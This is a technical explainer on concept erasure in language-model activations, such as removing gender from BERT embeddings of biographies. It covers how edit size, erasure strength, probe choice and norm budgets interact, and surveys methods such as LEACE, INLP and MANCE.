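# Concept erasure in neural network activations: how the size of the edit trades against the strength of the erasure

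## What concept erasure does and why the size of the edit matters

Concept erasure is a family of techniques for editing a neural network's internal state so that a chosen attribute, such as a person's gender or a word's part of speech, can no longer be read from it. A network passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. The list at one layer for one input is called an activation. It is a vector x with d coordinates. In the standard version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that erasure researchers still use, d is 768. The attribute to remove is called the concept, written Z. A function r, called the eraser, replaces each activation x with an edited one, r(x), which the later layers or a separate classifier then use. The network's weights stay the same.

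One activation holds many attributes in overlapping coordinates, so an eraser that removes gender will usually remove other information too. The further it moves the activations, the more of that information it risks removing. Researchers therefore report the size of the edit, usually as the mean squared distance between the original activation x and the edited activation r(x), and some set an upper limit on it, called a norm budget.

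### Gender in short biographies

The standard test uses a dataset of biographies. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) collected 397,340 short online biographies in English, labelled each with one of 28 professions, and inferred the subject's gender from the pronouns. The task is to predict the profession from the text after the opening sentence. One of the paper's classifiers, based only on which words occur, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but 11.6% of those it correctly identified, so a recruiter relying on it would have made an existing imbalance worse.

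De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names and words like "she" and "his" from the biographies, which shrank the gaps but did not remove all the information about gender. On a sample balanced by gender and profession, newly trained classifiers still predicted gender from the remaining words with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Words such as "husband" and "women" still revealed gender, and so many other words correlate with it that deleting them all was not feasible. Erasure therefore edits the activation instead of the text. BERT turns a biography into one vector, and the eraser edits that vector, aiming to make gender unreadable while keeping profession readable.

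To find out what information an activation contains, researchers train a probe, a classifier that predicts a concept from activations. A linear probe classifies using a weighted sum of the coordinates, wᵀx + b; a nonlinear probe, often a small neural network, can also use combinations of coordinates. After an edit, researchers can test for the concept with a frozen reader, which is a probe, or the rest of the network, fitted before the edit and left unchanged. A frozen reader may fail merely because the edit moved the information, so a refitted probe, trained afresh on the edited activations, is a harder test. Leakage is the refitted probe's accuracy on the erased concept minus the chance floor (the accuracy of always guessing the most common class), in percentage points.

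### What people use erasure for

Concept erasure can be used to make classifiers fairer. In 2023 Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, in *LEACE*, erased gender from BERT's activations for the biographies and tested a profession classifier on the result. Its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gender gap in the rate at which it recognised members of a profession (root mean square over professions) fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the erased activations, accuracy rose to 78.1% but the gap rose to 0.158, reversing nearly two thirds of the reduction. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, warn that erasure does not guarantee fairness, because the attribute may be entangled with content the task needs. They also warn that incomplete erasure can give a false sense of protection.

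The other use of concept erasure is to test whether a model relies on a concept. A probe cannot show this, because a network may carry information that its later layers never use. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) proposed a more direct test, which is to remove the concept from the activations, run the rest of the network, and see whether its behaviour changes. It found that a property can be easy for a probe to detect without the model using it for its main task.

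Edit size matters in this test because if the eraser removes more than the concept, the excess may cause some of the drop in performance. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with part of speech in BERT, erasing it at one layer at a time and measuring how well the model still filled in missing words. With their own eraser, the effect was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an older method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), had its greatest effect at layer 6. But INLP had removed 360 of the 768 dimensions by then, compared with 17 for the newer eraser. Belrose and colleagues thought it hard to attribute the layer-6 effect to part of speech at all, so a researcher who used only INLP would probably have identified the wrong layer.

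### Edit size, erasure strength and control damage

Edit size is the distance between the original and edited activations. Erasure strength is how little of the concept a stated class of readers can still recover. Control damage is the fall in probe accuracy on control concepts, the attributes that the edit should leave intact; for the biographies, the control concept is profession. These are three different quantities, although people often talk as if they were one, and two extreme erasers show the difference. Setting every activation to zero prevents any reader from recovering gender, but it also destroys profession and everything else. Returning every activation unchanged has an edit size of zero and does no damage, but it erases nothing.

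A large edit can also erase nothing. Adding the same vector c to every activation gives an edit whose size is the squared length of c, which can be arbitrarily large, but a refitted probe cancels the shift by changing its constant term b. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) analyses a less obvious case, a soft filter that shrinks some directions of the activation without deleting any. Such a filter has the form r(x) = m + A(x − m), where m is a fixed centre and A is an invertible matrix. For any linear probe with weights w on the original activations, a probe on the filtered activations with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw and an adjusted constant gives every input the same score. The filter therefore removes no information, although a probe fitted to limited data may do somewhat worse in practice. A frozen reader may still make large errors because it was never fitted to the filtered activations,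 so a change in the model's output is poor evidence that an eraser has erased anything.

Equally strong erasures can also do different amounts of damage. Simai and colleagues compared erasers on the BERT biographies at the point where a refitted probe predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, which is roughly chance on this dataset. Their own method left profession predictable with about 74% accuracy. Two versions of Obliviator, the nonlinear eraser from *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026), left it at about 56% and 61%.

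The strength of an erasure also depends on the probe used to test it, so calling a concept "erased" means little without naming the class of probes. Ravfogel and colleagues ran INLP on word vectors and tested whether classifiers could still tell male-biased from female-biased words. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network trained on the same edited vectors still reached 85.0%, but a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance.

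The real worry is damage to other concepts, and the reason to cap edit size is mostly that this damage is hard to measure in full. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) points out that the other concepts in an activation are usually unknown, so nobody can write a constraint to protect each one. Edit size can be measured without labels, but it is an imperfect proxy for damage. If an attribute lies along a direction in which activations barely vary, an eraser can remove it with a very small edit. *MANCE* instead limits damage to control concepts directly, for example by allowing profession accuracy to fall by at most one percentage point, but this protects only the concepts that have labels.

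### Five mathematical terms

The Euclidean norm of a vector v, written ‖v‖, is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. An eraser r moves an activation x a distance of ‖r(x) − x‖. The usual measure of edit size is the average squared distance across the data, written E‖r(x) − x‖².

The mean of a set of activations is the vector obtained by averaging each coordinate. A binary concept splits the data into two classes, each with its own mean, and the difference between those means is the mean gap, δ. In the biographies, δ points from the mean activation for men's biographies to the mean for women's.

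Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, and is calculated as the average product of their deviations from their means. The covariance matrix of the activations, Σ, contains the covariance of every pair of coordinates, with each coordinate's variance on the diagonal. A coordinate can also covary with the concept, which here is gender. If Z is 1 for a share p of the biographies and 0 for the rest, the covariance of coordinate i with Z is p(1 − p)δᵢ, so the coordinate is uncorrelated with gender exactly when its mean gap δᵢ is zero.

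A projection maps each point onto a smaller subspace, and applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. Removing a direction u of length 1 from an activation x means subtracting the part of x that lies along u, which gives x − (uᵀx)u. If gender is encoded in the first coordinate, this projection moves the activation (3, 1) to (0, 1), a distance of 3. If the first coordinate averages 2 over the whole dataset, setting it to 2 for every activation removes the differences just as thoroughly and moves this activation only 1. A projection is orthogonal if it moves each point at right angles to the subspace it lands in, and oblique otherwise.

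The rank of a linear map is the number of independent directions left in its output. The 360 dimensions that INLP removed from BERT were a loss of rank, which differs from edit size because activations vary more along some directions than others. When an orthogonal projection keeps the overall mean in place, its edit size is the sum of the variances along the directions it removes, so removing one high-variance direction can be a larger edit than removing a hundred directions with almost no variance.

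### Two ways to state the task

Let L(r) be the leakage that the best probe in a stated class finds after the edit. Someone who has to meet a standard of erasure wants the smallest edit that reaches it:

minimise E‖r(x) − x‖² subject to L(r) ≤ ℓ.

Someone who can afford only so much disturbance, or who wants to compare methods on equal terms, fixes a norm budget B and asks for the strongest erasure within it:

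minimise L(r) subject to E‖r(x) − x‖² ≤ B.

Both problems describe the same curve of leakage against edit size. If D is the smallest edit that brings leakage down to ℓ, then every eraser with a budget below D must leak more than ℓ. The curve starts at the leakage of the unedited activations and comes down as the budget grows. Belrose and colleagues solved the first problem at the point where leakage to linear probes reaches zero, for erasers that apply a matrix and add a constant. For nonlinear probes, nobody has found the exact curve, and a method gives only points on or above it.

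Another approach is to combine both aims in a weighted sum, as Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) did in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* for word vectors, which are fixed vectors that each represent a single word. Their "soft" method looks for a linear map that minimises the change to the vectors plus λ times the gender component left in words that ought to be neutral. They set λ to 0.2 and found that the method removed less bias than deleting the gender direction outright. Their unusual measure of change compares the inner products between pairs of word vectors before and after the edit, so rotating the whole space would count as no change even though every vector moves.

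### From word vectors to nonlinear erasure

The present line of methods begins with the outright deletion in that 2016 work. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the main direction shared by differences such as "she" minus "he" and projected neutral words off it. Among the top 150 analogies that the vectors produced for "she" and "he", the share that crowd workers judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. INLP (2020) learned its directions from data by repeatedly training a linear classifier and projecting out the direction it used. After ten rounds, a linear classifier sorted words by gender bias with 54.4% accuracy, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions taken from hand-picked word pairs. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues' *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) recast the problem as a contest between a projection that removes the concept and a linear predictor that tries to recover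 it. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) extended the contest to nonlinear predictors, and reported that one of them could still classify gender with over 99% accuracy after a linear erasure. In 2023, LEACE replaced the iterative linear searches with a formula. Most of the newer work targets nonlinear predictors. Saillenfest and Lemberger's *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) makes the distributions of the classes match. Obliviator (2026) trains a series of encoders to remove statistical dependence on the concept, and MANCE (2026) keeps each step of the edit close to activations that natural inputs produce. In October 2026, Simai and colleagues introduced a method with a network that must rebuild the original activation from the erased one plus the concept label. They prove that no predictor can recover the concept after erasure if the rebuilding is perfect and the erased vector is fully independent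 of the concept, but training on a finite dataset may not meet these conditions.

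## Measuring how much of the concept is left

Measured leakage depends on the probe and the data used to train it, so the measurement needs a fixed procedure. Avitan and colleagues used the same procedure in 39 tests covering 13 language models and three concepts. In each test, they drew 12,000 labelled activations and split them into 7,200 rows for training, 2,400 for validation and 2,400 for testing, with the same class proportions in each part. They fitted the eraser on the training rows and applied it to all three parts. They then trained a new probe on the edited training rows, used the validation rows to decide when to stop, and measured its accuracy on the edited test rows. Leakage was the probe's accuracy minus the chance floor. In Simai and colleagues' split of the biographies, 53.7% of the subjects are men, so the chance floor is 53.7% and a probe with 56% accuracy shows a leakage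 of 2.3 percentage points.

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) shows why a new probe is needed. Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to classify the sentiment of tweets alongside an adversary, a second network that tried to predict the author's race from the first one's activations. By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, where guessing gives 50%. But a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary, trained on the same tweets, reached 56.0%, so the training had worked only against that particular adversary. On 166,000 tweets that weren't used in the adversarial training, a new classifier reached 59.7%.

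### Guardedness against a class of readers

Elazar and Goldberg called an attribute guarded if nobody can train a classifier to predict it better than chance. No experiment can establish that, since there is always another classifier to try. Belrose and colleagues therefore define guardedness against a stated class of predictors, V. Let L be a loss function, which scores a prediction against the true label (lower is better). The edited activations guard Z against V if the best predictor η in V does no better than the best constant guess b:

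min over η in V of E[L(η(r(x)), Z)] = min over b of E[L(b, Z)].

Linear guardedness is the case where V contains all linear predictors and the equality holds for every convex loss, including the loss used in logistic regression. A concept is linearly guarded exactly when all its classes have the same mean activation.

A concept can meet this condition and still be easy to read. Suppose two classes are equally common, and one coordinate is normally distributed in each with a mean of zero, but with a standard deviation of 1 in class A and 3 in class B. Given enough data, logistic regression learns a weight of zero and scores 50%. A classifier that predicts B whenever the coordinate is more than 1.57 from zero is right 74% of the time, and a small neural network can learn that rule. Even a linear classifier can get 62%, by predicting B only when the coordinate is above 1.57. The guarantee covers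 linear probes trained in the ordinary way but not every threshold set by hand, because accuracy is not a convex loss.

Real activations have the same weakness. After LEACE, Avitan and colleagues' neural probe still beat the floor by about 18 points on average. Some erasers guard against a larger class of readers by mapping activations into a richer feature space and erasing linearly there, but Akbari and colleagues point out that this stops only readers that are linear in that space. To defeat every reader, the edited activation must be statistically independent of the concept. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can generally achieve this without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a network could store a concept in something like encrypted form.

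Any one probe's score is therefore a lower bound on leakage, apart from sampling error, and a weak probe makes the erasure look more complete than it is. Simai and colleagues used a probe with five hidden layers, trained it three times from different starting points and kept the highest accuracy. Much of the earlier work used a single hidden layer of 100 units. Akbari and colleagues took the highest accuracy among several nonlinear probes and found that the best earlier erasers still left it 8 to 14 points above chance. Avitan and colleagues measured leakage with a probe of 128 hidden units trained for 200 steps, while the probe that guides their eraser has 512 units and trains for 800, so their leakage figures may well be too low.

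### Refitted probes and frozen readers

An edit can make a frozen probe miss a concept while making the concept easier to detect with a refitted probe. Simai and colleagues found this when they edited the final-layer activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, to make toxic prompts look harmless. One of their methods, activation addition, adds a fixed vector. After this edit, a frozen probe classified 99.4% of the toxic activations as non-toxic, but probes refitted on the edited activations detected toxicity with 100% accuracy, up from 86.8% before the edit. Adding the same vector to every activation cannot improve a refitted probe's accuracy, so the shift presumably differed between the two classes and moved them further apart.

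Refitted probes can miss information too. MiMiC, a method that matches the mean and covariance of one class to those of another, lowered the accuracy of refitted probes to 71.3% in the same experiment. But its edit is invertible, and when Simai and colleagues undid it, refitted probes reached 84.9%. Undoing an edit adds no information, so the edited activations must already have contained the information behind the extra 13.6 points.

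Which test to use depends on the purpose. Anyone who will release activations, or train new classifiers on them, needs a refitted probe, because refitting can change the result. The gender gap of the profession classifier for the biographies, for example, nearly doubled when Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier after erasure. If the edited activations will only feed one fixed classifier, a frozen reader is enough, but the result holds only for that classifier. Amnesic probing needs both tests, because a change in the network's behaviour can count as evidence that the network relied on the concept only after a refitted probe confirms that the concept is gone.

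Another way to test how much of the concept is left is to train a network from scratch on the erased data. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) found that LEACE reliably made features harder for such networks to learn. Quadratic erasers, which are meant to block a broader class of classifiers than LEACE does, all backfired.

### Accuracy below the chance floor

With two equally common classes, a leakage of −10 points is as bad as +10, because reversing the answers of a probe that is right 40% of the time makes it right 60% of the time. Avitan and colleagues therefore choose between edits by the absolute value of leakage, and describe negative values as over-erasing. A refitted probe scores below the floor when the pattern it learned on the training rows is reversed on the test rows, which can happen if the eraser overcorrects the rows it was fitted on.

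Accuracy below the floor is harder to interpret when the classes are unequal. A probe that ignores the biographies and guesses "man" at random 53.7% of the time is right 50.3% of the time. That is 3.4 points below the floor, but reversing its guesses would recover no information about gender. Testing on equal numbers from each class avoids this problem.

Small deviations in either direction may also be noise. With 2,400 test rows, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about one point; with the 300 test images that Avitan and colleagues used for each facial attribute, it is nearly three. Their counts of concepts "at chance" are therefore less exact than they look, since a concept counts if its leakage is within half a point of zero. They also report, from each eraser's sequence of edits, the permitted step whose leakage is closest to zero, which favours steps that came close by luck.

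### Why guarantees weaken on new data

A linear eraser can make the class means exactly equal on the rows used to fit it. On new rows the means will differ a little, because the eraser removed an estimate of the mean gap, δ̂, and not the true gap δ. A simple calculation gives the size of the error. Suppose that there are n rows, half in each class, and that within a class every coordinate varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. Each coordinate of a class mean then has an error variance of 2/n, and each coordinate of the gap has 4/n. Over d coordinates,

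E‖δ̂ − δ‖² = 4d/n.

Avitan and colleagues had 7,200 training rows, and their largest models had 5,376 coordinates. This gives a squared error of 2.99, so the error typically has a length of 1.73. If the true gap has a length of 2, the error is nearly as long as the gap.

An eraser that deletes the direction of δ̂ leaves the part of δ at right angles to it. When d is large, the error is almost perpendicular to δ, so the length g of the remaining gap is given by

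g² ≈ ‖δ‖² × (4d/n) / (‖δ‖² + 4d/n).

The best possible linear classifier then has accuracy Φ(g/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a true gap of 2, its accuracy is 84.1% before the edit, and the table shows what is left afterwards. In the last column, the probe's weights are the difference between the class means of n new rows.

| Coordinates (d) | Rows (n) | Error in δ̂ | Remaining gap (g) | Best linear reader | Probe trained on new rows |
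|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 896 | 7,200 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 63.0% | 59.0% |
| 5,376 | 7,200 | 1.73 | 1.31 | 74.3% | 65.3% |
| 5,376 | 4,194,304 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 51.4% | 51.0% |

A linear probe trained on the rows used to fit the eraser would show zero leakage, even in the second case, where the best classifier is right 74% of the time. The edited class means are identical on those rows, so the probe learns to make the same guess for every input. The eraser, the probe and the final score therefore each need separate rows, and holding out only the test rows is not enough. This fits Elazar and Goldberg's finding that new tweets leaked more than the ones used in training.

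More data largely solves the problem, so the ratio d/n is worth checking before trusting a guarantee. The last case in the table uses the number of tokens on which Belrose and colleagues fitted LEACE for large language models (2²², or about 4.2 million), with another slice of the same size for evaluation. The percentages are only illustrative, because real activations have correlated coordinates with unequal variances.

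### The case against probing classifiers

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) raises an objection that better data and stronger probes do not resolve. A probe learns whatever predicts the label, which may include features of other concepts. This was already known to happen when those features improve accuracy, but Kumar and colleagues proved that it can happen even when they do not.

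Their proof assumes conditions that favour the probe. The concept and the main task occupy separate coordinates, and the concept's own coordinates separate its classes perfectly. The probe is a maximum-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest points. If the main-task coordinates also separate the concept's classes among those nearest points, the probe can widen the margin by giving these coordinates some weight. The best probe therefore uses them, even though the concept's coordinates alone would give 100% accuracy.

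If a gender probe's direction also has a profession component, deleting that direction damages the main task of predicting profession. Suppose the first coordinate encodes profession, the second encodes gender, and the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8). Two people have the same profession but different genders, with activations (1, 2) and (1, −2). Projecting out the probe's direction moves them to (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2). A profession classifier based on the sign of the first coordinate gave both people the same label before the edit, but now separates them by gender.

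To test this on real data, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the classifiers could not learn to use it. They then froze the classifiers and ran INLP on the activations. A good eraser should have left their accuracy unchanged. In a task of detecting contradictions between sentences, with the presence of negation words as the concept, the classifier fell to random guessing at every nonzero correlation between task and concept. On two Twitter tasks, with gender and race as the concepts, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping INLP early did not reliably help. In a synthetic task where the task and concept labels agreed in 80% of examples, INLP had made the classifier more dependent on the concept by the time its accuracy began to drop.

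These results undermine amnesic probing with INLP, which would have led to the conclusion that the clean classifiers relied on the concept. They are weaker evidence that INLP destroyed the task information, because a frozen classifier also fails when the information has moved but is still in the activations. But the paper also proves that repeated projection keeps shrinking the activations and can eventually erase everything.

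The objection affects detection as well as removal. If the task and concept labels agree in 80% of examples, features that encode only the task will predict the concept with about 80% accuracy. A probe that is 80% accurate after erasure may therefore mean that the concept is gone or that some of it remains. Simai and colleagues ran into the same limit with toxicity, which a prompt's topic alone predicts with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Reducing leakage to zero in such a case means deleting some information about the topic.

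Kumar and colleagues proposed two checks. The first is to run the eraser on a clean classifier, which does not use the concept, and confirm that the classifier does not start using it. The second is a spuriousness score, |1 − a/a*|, where a is the edited classifier's accuracy on examples where the usual correlation between task and concept does not hold, and a* is a clean classifier's accuracy on the same examples. If the clean classifier scores 80% and the edited one 60%, the score is 0.25.

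LEACE solves part of the problem by calculating what to delete from class means and covariances, which avoids both a trained probe that could slant towards the hardest points and a long series of projections. It does not solve the problem of correlated concepts. If profession and gender are each coded as +1 or −1 and agree in 80% of the data, the average profession value is 0.6 for one gender and −0.6 for the other. The gap between the gender means then has a profession component of 1.2, which any linear eraser that equalises the means must remove. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) found that LEACE did some damage to information unrelated to its target concept, but could not determine whether LEACE's incomplete separation of the concept came from spurious correlations or from nonlinear encoding.

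Balancing the data helps where labels allow it. Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested their attackers on tweets in which sentiment did not predict race, so the attackers could not infer race by detecting sentiment. Akbari and colleagues instead skewed the data, making as much as 80% of each sentiment class one race, and found that erasure reduced sentiment accuracy more as the skew grew. MANCE still takes its direction from a trained probe, and Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any method that does so will fail in similar ways.

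## Measuring the size of the edit and setting a limit on it

Researchers have several ways to measure how far an eraser moves activations, and the same edit can look small by one measure and large by another.

### Six measures on one example

A small example has four activations with two coordinates each: (16, 1) and (8, 1) from one class, and (16, −1) and (8, −1) from the other. Only the second coordinate encodes the concept. The mean is (12, 0), the variances are 16 and 1, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. Edit A sets the second coordinate to its mean of 0, which erases the concept. Edit B sets the first coordinate to its mean of 12, which destroys other information but leaves the concept intact.

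| Measure | Formula | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance of one activation | ‖r(x) − x‖ | 1 | 4 |
| Mean squared distance | E‖r(x) − x‖² | 1 | 16 |
| Share of variance | E‖r(x) − x‖² / tr Σ | 5.9% | 94.1% |
| Distance relative to the activation's norm | ‖r(x) − x‖ / ‖x‖ | 6.2% or 12.4% | 25.0% or 49.6% |
| Mean squared Mahalanobis distance | E[(r(x) − x)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r(x) − x)] | 1 | 1 |
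| Dimensions removed | rank of Σ minus rank of the covariance of r(x) | 1 | 1 |

The mean squared distance gives long moves extra weight. If half the activations move a distance of 1 and half move a distance of 3, the mean distance is 2 but the mean squared distance is 5. The square root of the mean squared distance, about 2.24 here, is the root-mean-square distance, which has the same units as the activations.

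The trace of the covariance matrix, tr Σ, is the sum of the variances, here 17. Dividing the edit's size by tr Σ gives the share of the total variance that an orthogonal projection deletes, provided the projection keeps the mean in place. Dividing by the norm gives a different answer because the norm also depends on the mean. Adding 100 to every first coordinate would leave the variances and the distances between activations unchanged, but it would reduce edit A's size to less than 1% of the norm.

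Mahalanobis distance divides the squared movement along each direction by the variance there, so edit B's move of 4 counts the same as edit A's move of 1. This is the same as measuring ordinary distance after whitening, a change of coordinates that gives every direction a variance of 1. Belrose and colleagues define edit size in a way that allows many such weightings, and LEACE is the smallest linear erasure under all of them.

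For LEACE, the mean squared Mahalanobis distance counts the dimensions removed. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one whitened direction when the concept is binary. That direction has a variance of 1, so the mean squared distance on the fitting data is exactly 1 for any such concept with a nonzero mean gap, however far apart the classes are. The distance therefore can't be used to tell which of two binary concepts takes the larger edit to erase.

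Mahalanobis distance also needs a good estimate of the covariance matrix. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, random matrix theory predicts estimated variances between about 0.42 and 1.83 with 7,200 rows and 896 coordinates. With 5,376 coordinates the range is about 0.02 to 3.5, and inverting the matrix would overweight movement along the direction with the smallest estimated variance by a factor of about 54.

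An invertible soft filter removes no dimensions, however far it moves the activations, and two edits that remove the same number of dimensions can move them by very different distances. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, removing one direction with LEACE cut the balanced accuracy of refitted linear probes (the average of their accuracies on the two classes) from 0.893 to 0.663, while removing one random direction left it at 0.893. The random projections were matched to LEACE in rank but not in edit size, so they may have been much smaller edits.

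The size of the edit is undefined for some erasers. Avitan and colleagues note that Obliviator's output can have a different number of coordinates from its input, and r(x) − x is then undefined.

### Why an absolute limit does not transfer between models

The scale of activations is arbitrary. If every activation at a layer were ten times as large and the weights applied to it a tenth as large, the network would produce the same outputs and the same information could be recovered with probes. But every edit would be ten times as long, and the mean squared distance between the original and edited activations would be a hundred times as large.

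Width causes a similar problem, because a fixed cap allows a smaller relative edit when activations have a larger norm, and the norm tends to grow with width. If every coordinate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, activations have a typical norm of √d, where d is the number of coordinates. The narrowest and widest language models on which Avitan and colleagues tested their eraser were Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 896 coordinates, and Gemma-3-27B, with 5,376. Their typical norms would be 29.9 and 73.3, so a cap of 10 would let an activation move by 33% of its norm in the first model and 14% in the second. If the wider model's coordinates had a standard deviation of 3, its figure would fall to 4.5%.

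Activation scale also varies between layers of the same model. *Angular Steering* (2025) found that activation norms grew exponentially with depth in every model it tested, and that the growth differed even between models from the same family. The paper is about steering, which edits activations to change a model's behaviour rather than to erase a concept, but the same problem of units applies to erasure.

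Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, showed that measuring edits in raw units can contribute to a false finding. They steered models by adding the difference between a concept's mean activation and a neutral baseline. Across Qwen3 models of different sizes, that vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation norm, with no clear relation to model size. In raw units, larger models appeared easier to steer. The trend was no longer significant once they set the edit as a fraction of the norm and chose the layer and strength on held-out concepts. Units were only part of the cause, because correcting the layer and strength or the measure of success also removed the trend.

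Dividing the size of an edit by the norm or variance of the activations corrects for differences in scale. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) divides the length of the edit by the typical norm of unedited activations at that layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the size of each edit as a fraction of the norm of the activation being edited. It also compares methods that are controlled by a rotation angle or an interpolation weight. These settings don't translate directly into distances, so a researcher has to measure ‖r(x) − x‖ after the edit to put such methods on one scale.

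Dividing the size of an edit by the layer's average activation norm is safe only if norms at that layer are similar. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured norms at the last token of each text and found that their standard deviation was at most 14.6% of their mean in the later layers of eight models. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found that the same ratio at the last prompt token was 6% to 9% in Llama and Qwen models, but 52.7% in Gemma-2-9B. When they pooled all the prompt tokens, the ratio rose to between 100% and 479%, partly because the first token can have a disproportionately large norm. Including first tokens in the average would make edits to other tokens look smaller than they are.

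None of these normalisations determines how the limit on the edit should grow with the model's width. If every direction has the same variance, a limit of 1% of the total variance allows an edit to delete almost 9 directions in a model with 896 coordinates and almost 54 in one with 5,376. Linear erasure of a binary concept needs only one direction in either model, so the same percentage is a much looser limit in the wider one.

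It is also useful to compare the size of an edit with the distance between the class means. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered a vision-language model at layers where the mean activation norm was about 244 to 391 and the differences between class means had lengths of 33 to 59. An edit as long as the full norm would have been about seven times as long as these differences, and a limit of 10% of the norm would still allow an edit about 70% as long. Anyone who sets a limit relative to the norm should therefore also calculate ‖r(x) − x‖ / ‖δ‖, the length of the edit divided by the distance between the class means.

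### Limiting the average or every activation

A limit on the mean squared distance, E‖r(x) − x‖² ≤ B, lets a few activations move very far. If 99 activations don't move and one moves a distance of 10, the mean squared distance is 1, the same as if all 100 had moved a distance of 1. In general, at most a fraction B/t² of the activations can move a distance of t or more.

A projection moves some activations farther than others even without outliers, because it moves each activation in proportion to its deviation along the deleted direction. If those deviations follow a normal distribution, about 0.27% of activations move more than three times the root-mean-square distance.

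A uniform cap prevents this by shortening any move longer than c:

x + min(1, c / ‖r(x) − x‖) · (r(x) − x).

The cap restricts the edit most for the activations that encode the concept most strongly. In a set of biographies, for instance, the people whose gender is clearest from the text would get the least protection. Suppose one coordinate encodes the concept, with values 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 4.5 in one class and the corresponding negative values in the other. Setting the coordinate to zero erases the concept completely. With a cap of 1, the six weak activations reach zero, but the two strong ones stop at 3.5 and −3.5. The mean gap falls only from 3 to 1.75, so the concept is not linearly guarded. A probe can classify both strong activations and does no better than chance on the other six, which gives an expected accuracy of 62.5%.

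A limit on the average edit size suits comparisons between erasers and allows the smallest linear edit to be calculated with a formula. A cap on each edit is safer when the edited activations go back into a model and one extreme edit could spoil an output. The cap can be set for each activation as a fraction of its norm or, as in MANCE, of its distance to nearby activations. Under an average limit, it helps to report the 99th percentile of the edit distances as well as the root mean square, which doesn't show large individual edits.

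### Limiting each step, the total, or every layer

Many erasers work in steps, and a limit on each step is not the same as a limit on the whole edit, because the total also depends on the directions of the steps. MANCE takes 60 steps, each no longer than a tenth of a local radius, which is the average distance from the activation to its nearest neighbours among the unedited activations. If the radius stayed the same, 60 full steps in one direction would move the activation 6 radii. Sixty full steps at right angles to one another would move it 0.77 radii, and steps that kept reversing could return it to where it started.

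Avitan and colleagues recalculate the radius from the activation's current position before every step, so an activation that moves away from its neighbours gets a larger radius and may take a longer next step. Each step can lengthen the radius by up to 10%. MANCE sets no separate limit on total distance, so the cap on each step only limits the total to 1.1⁶⁰ − 1, or about 300, original radii. Real edits are unlikely to come close to that, since each step follows directions in which nearby activations vary.

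To enforce a total budget R, an eraser can measure the distance from the original activation x₀ after each step and pull the current activation xₜ back if it has gone too far:

x₀ + min(1, R / ‖xₜ − x₀‖) · (xₜ − x₀).

Small edits at several layers can add up to a large one. Belrose and colleagues' concept scrubbing applies LEACE at every layer in turn, so each layer receives activations that earlier edits have changed. If 32 edits each moved an activation by 5% of its norm, the norm stayed constant across layers, and later layers carried every edit forward unchanged, the total change would be 160% of the norm if the edits all pointed in the same direction and about 28% if they were all at right angles to each other.

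Later layers can amplify an earlier edit or partly undo it, so adding up the edits only roughly estimates their total effect. A researcher should measure both the edit made at each layer and the distance between the final activations and those from an unedited run on the same text.

### Whether Euclidean distance is the right quantity

Euclidean distance combines a change in an activation's direction with a change in its length. If an edit turns an activation through an angle θ and multiplies its norm by β, then

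‖r(x) − x‖² = ‖x‖² [(β − 1)² + 2β(1 − cos θ)].

Lengthening an activation of norm 10 by 20% moves it 2. Turning it by 11.5° without changing its length also moves it 2.

Aparin and Gaintseva tested these two changes separately. They used seven Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and edited one layer three quarters of the way through each. Their concepts were truthfulness (from the TruthfulQA dataset), sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB) and toxicity (CivilComments).

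The first test compared linear probes trained on the original activations, on activations rescaled to length 1, and on the norm alone. Rescaling changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points across the 28 model-dataset pairs. Norm-only probes scored between 45.2% and 57.9%. These concepts are therefore almost entirely readable from direction. The 57.9% is not negligible, though, because it came from Qwen2.5-7B on truthfulness, where the full activation gave only 70.1%. A linear eraser can also leave the classes with different typical norms.

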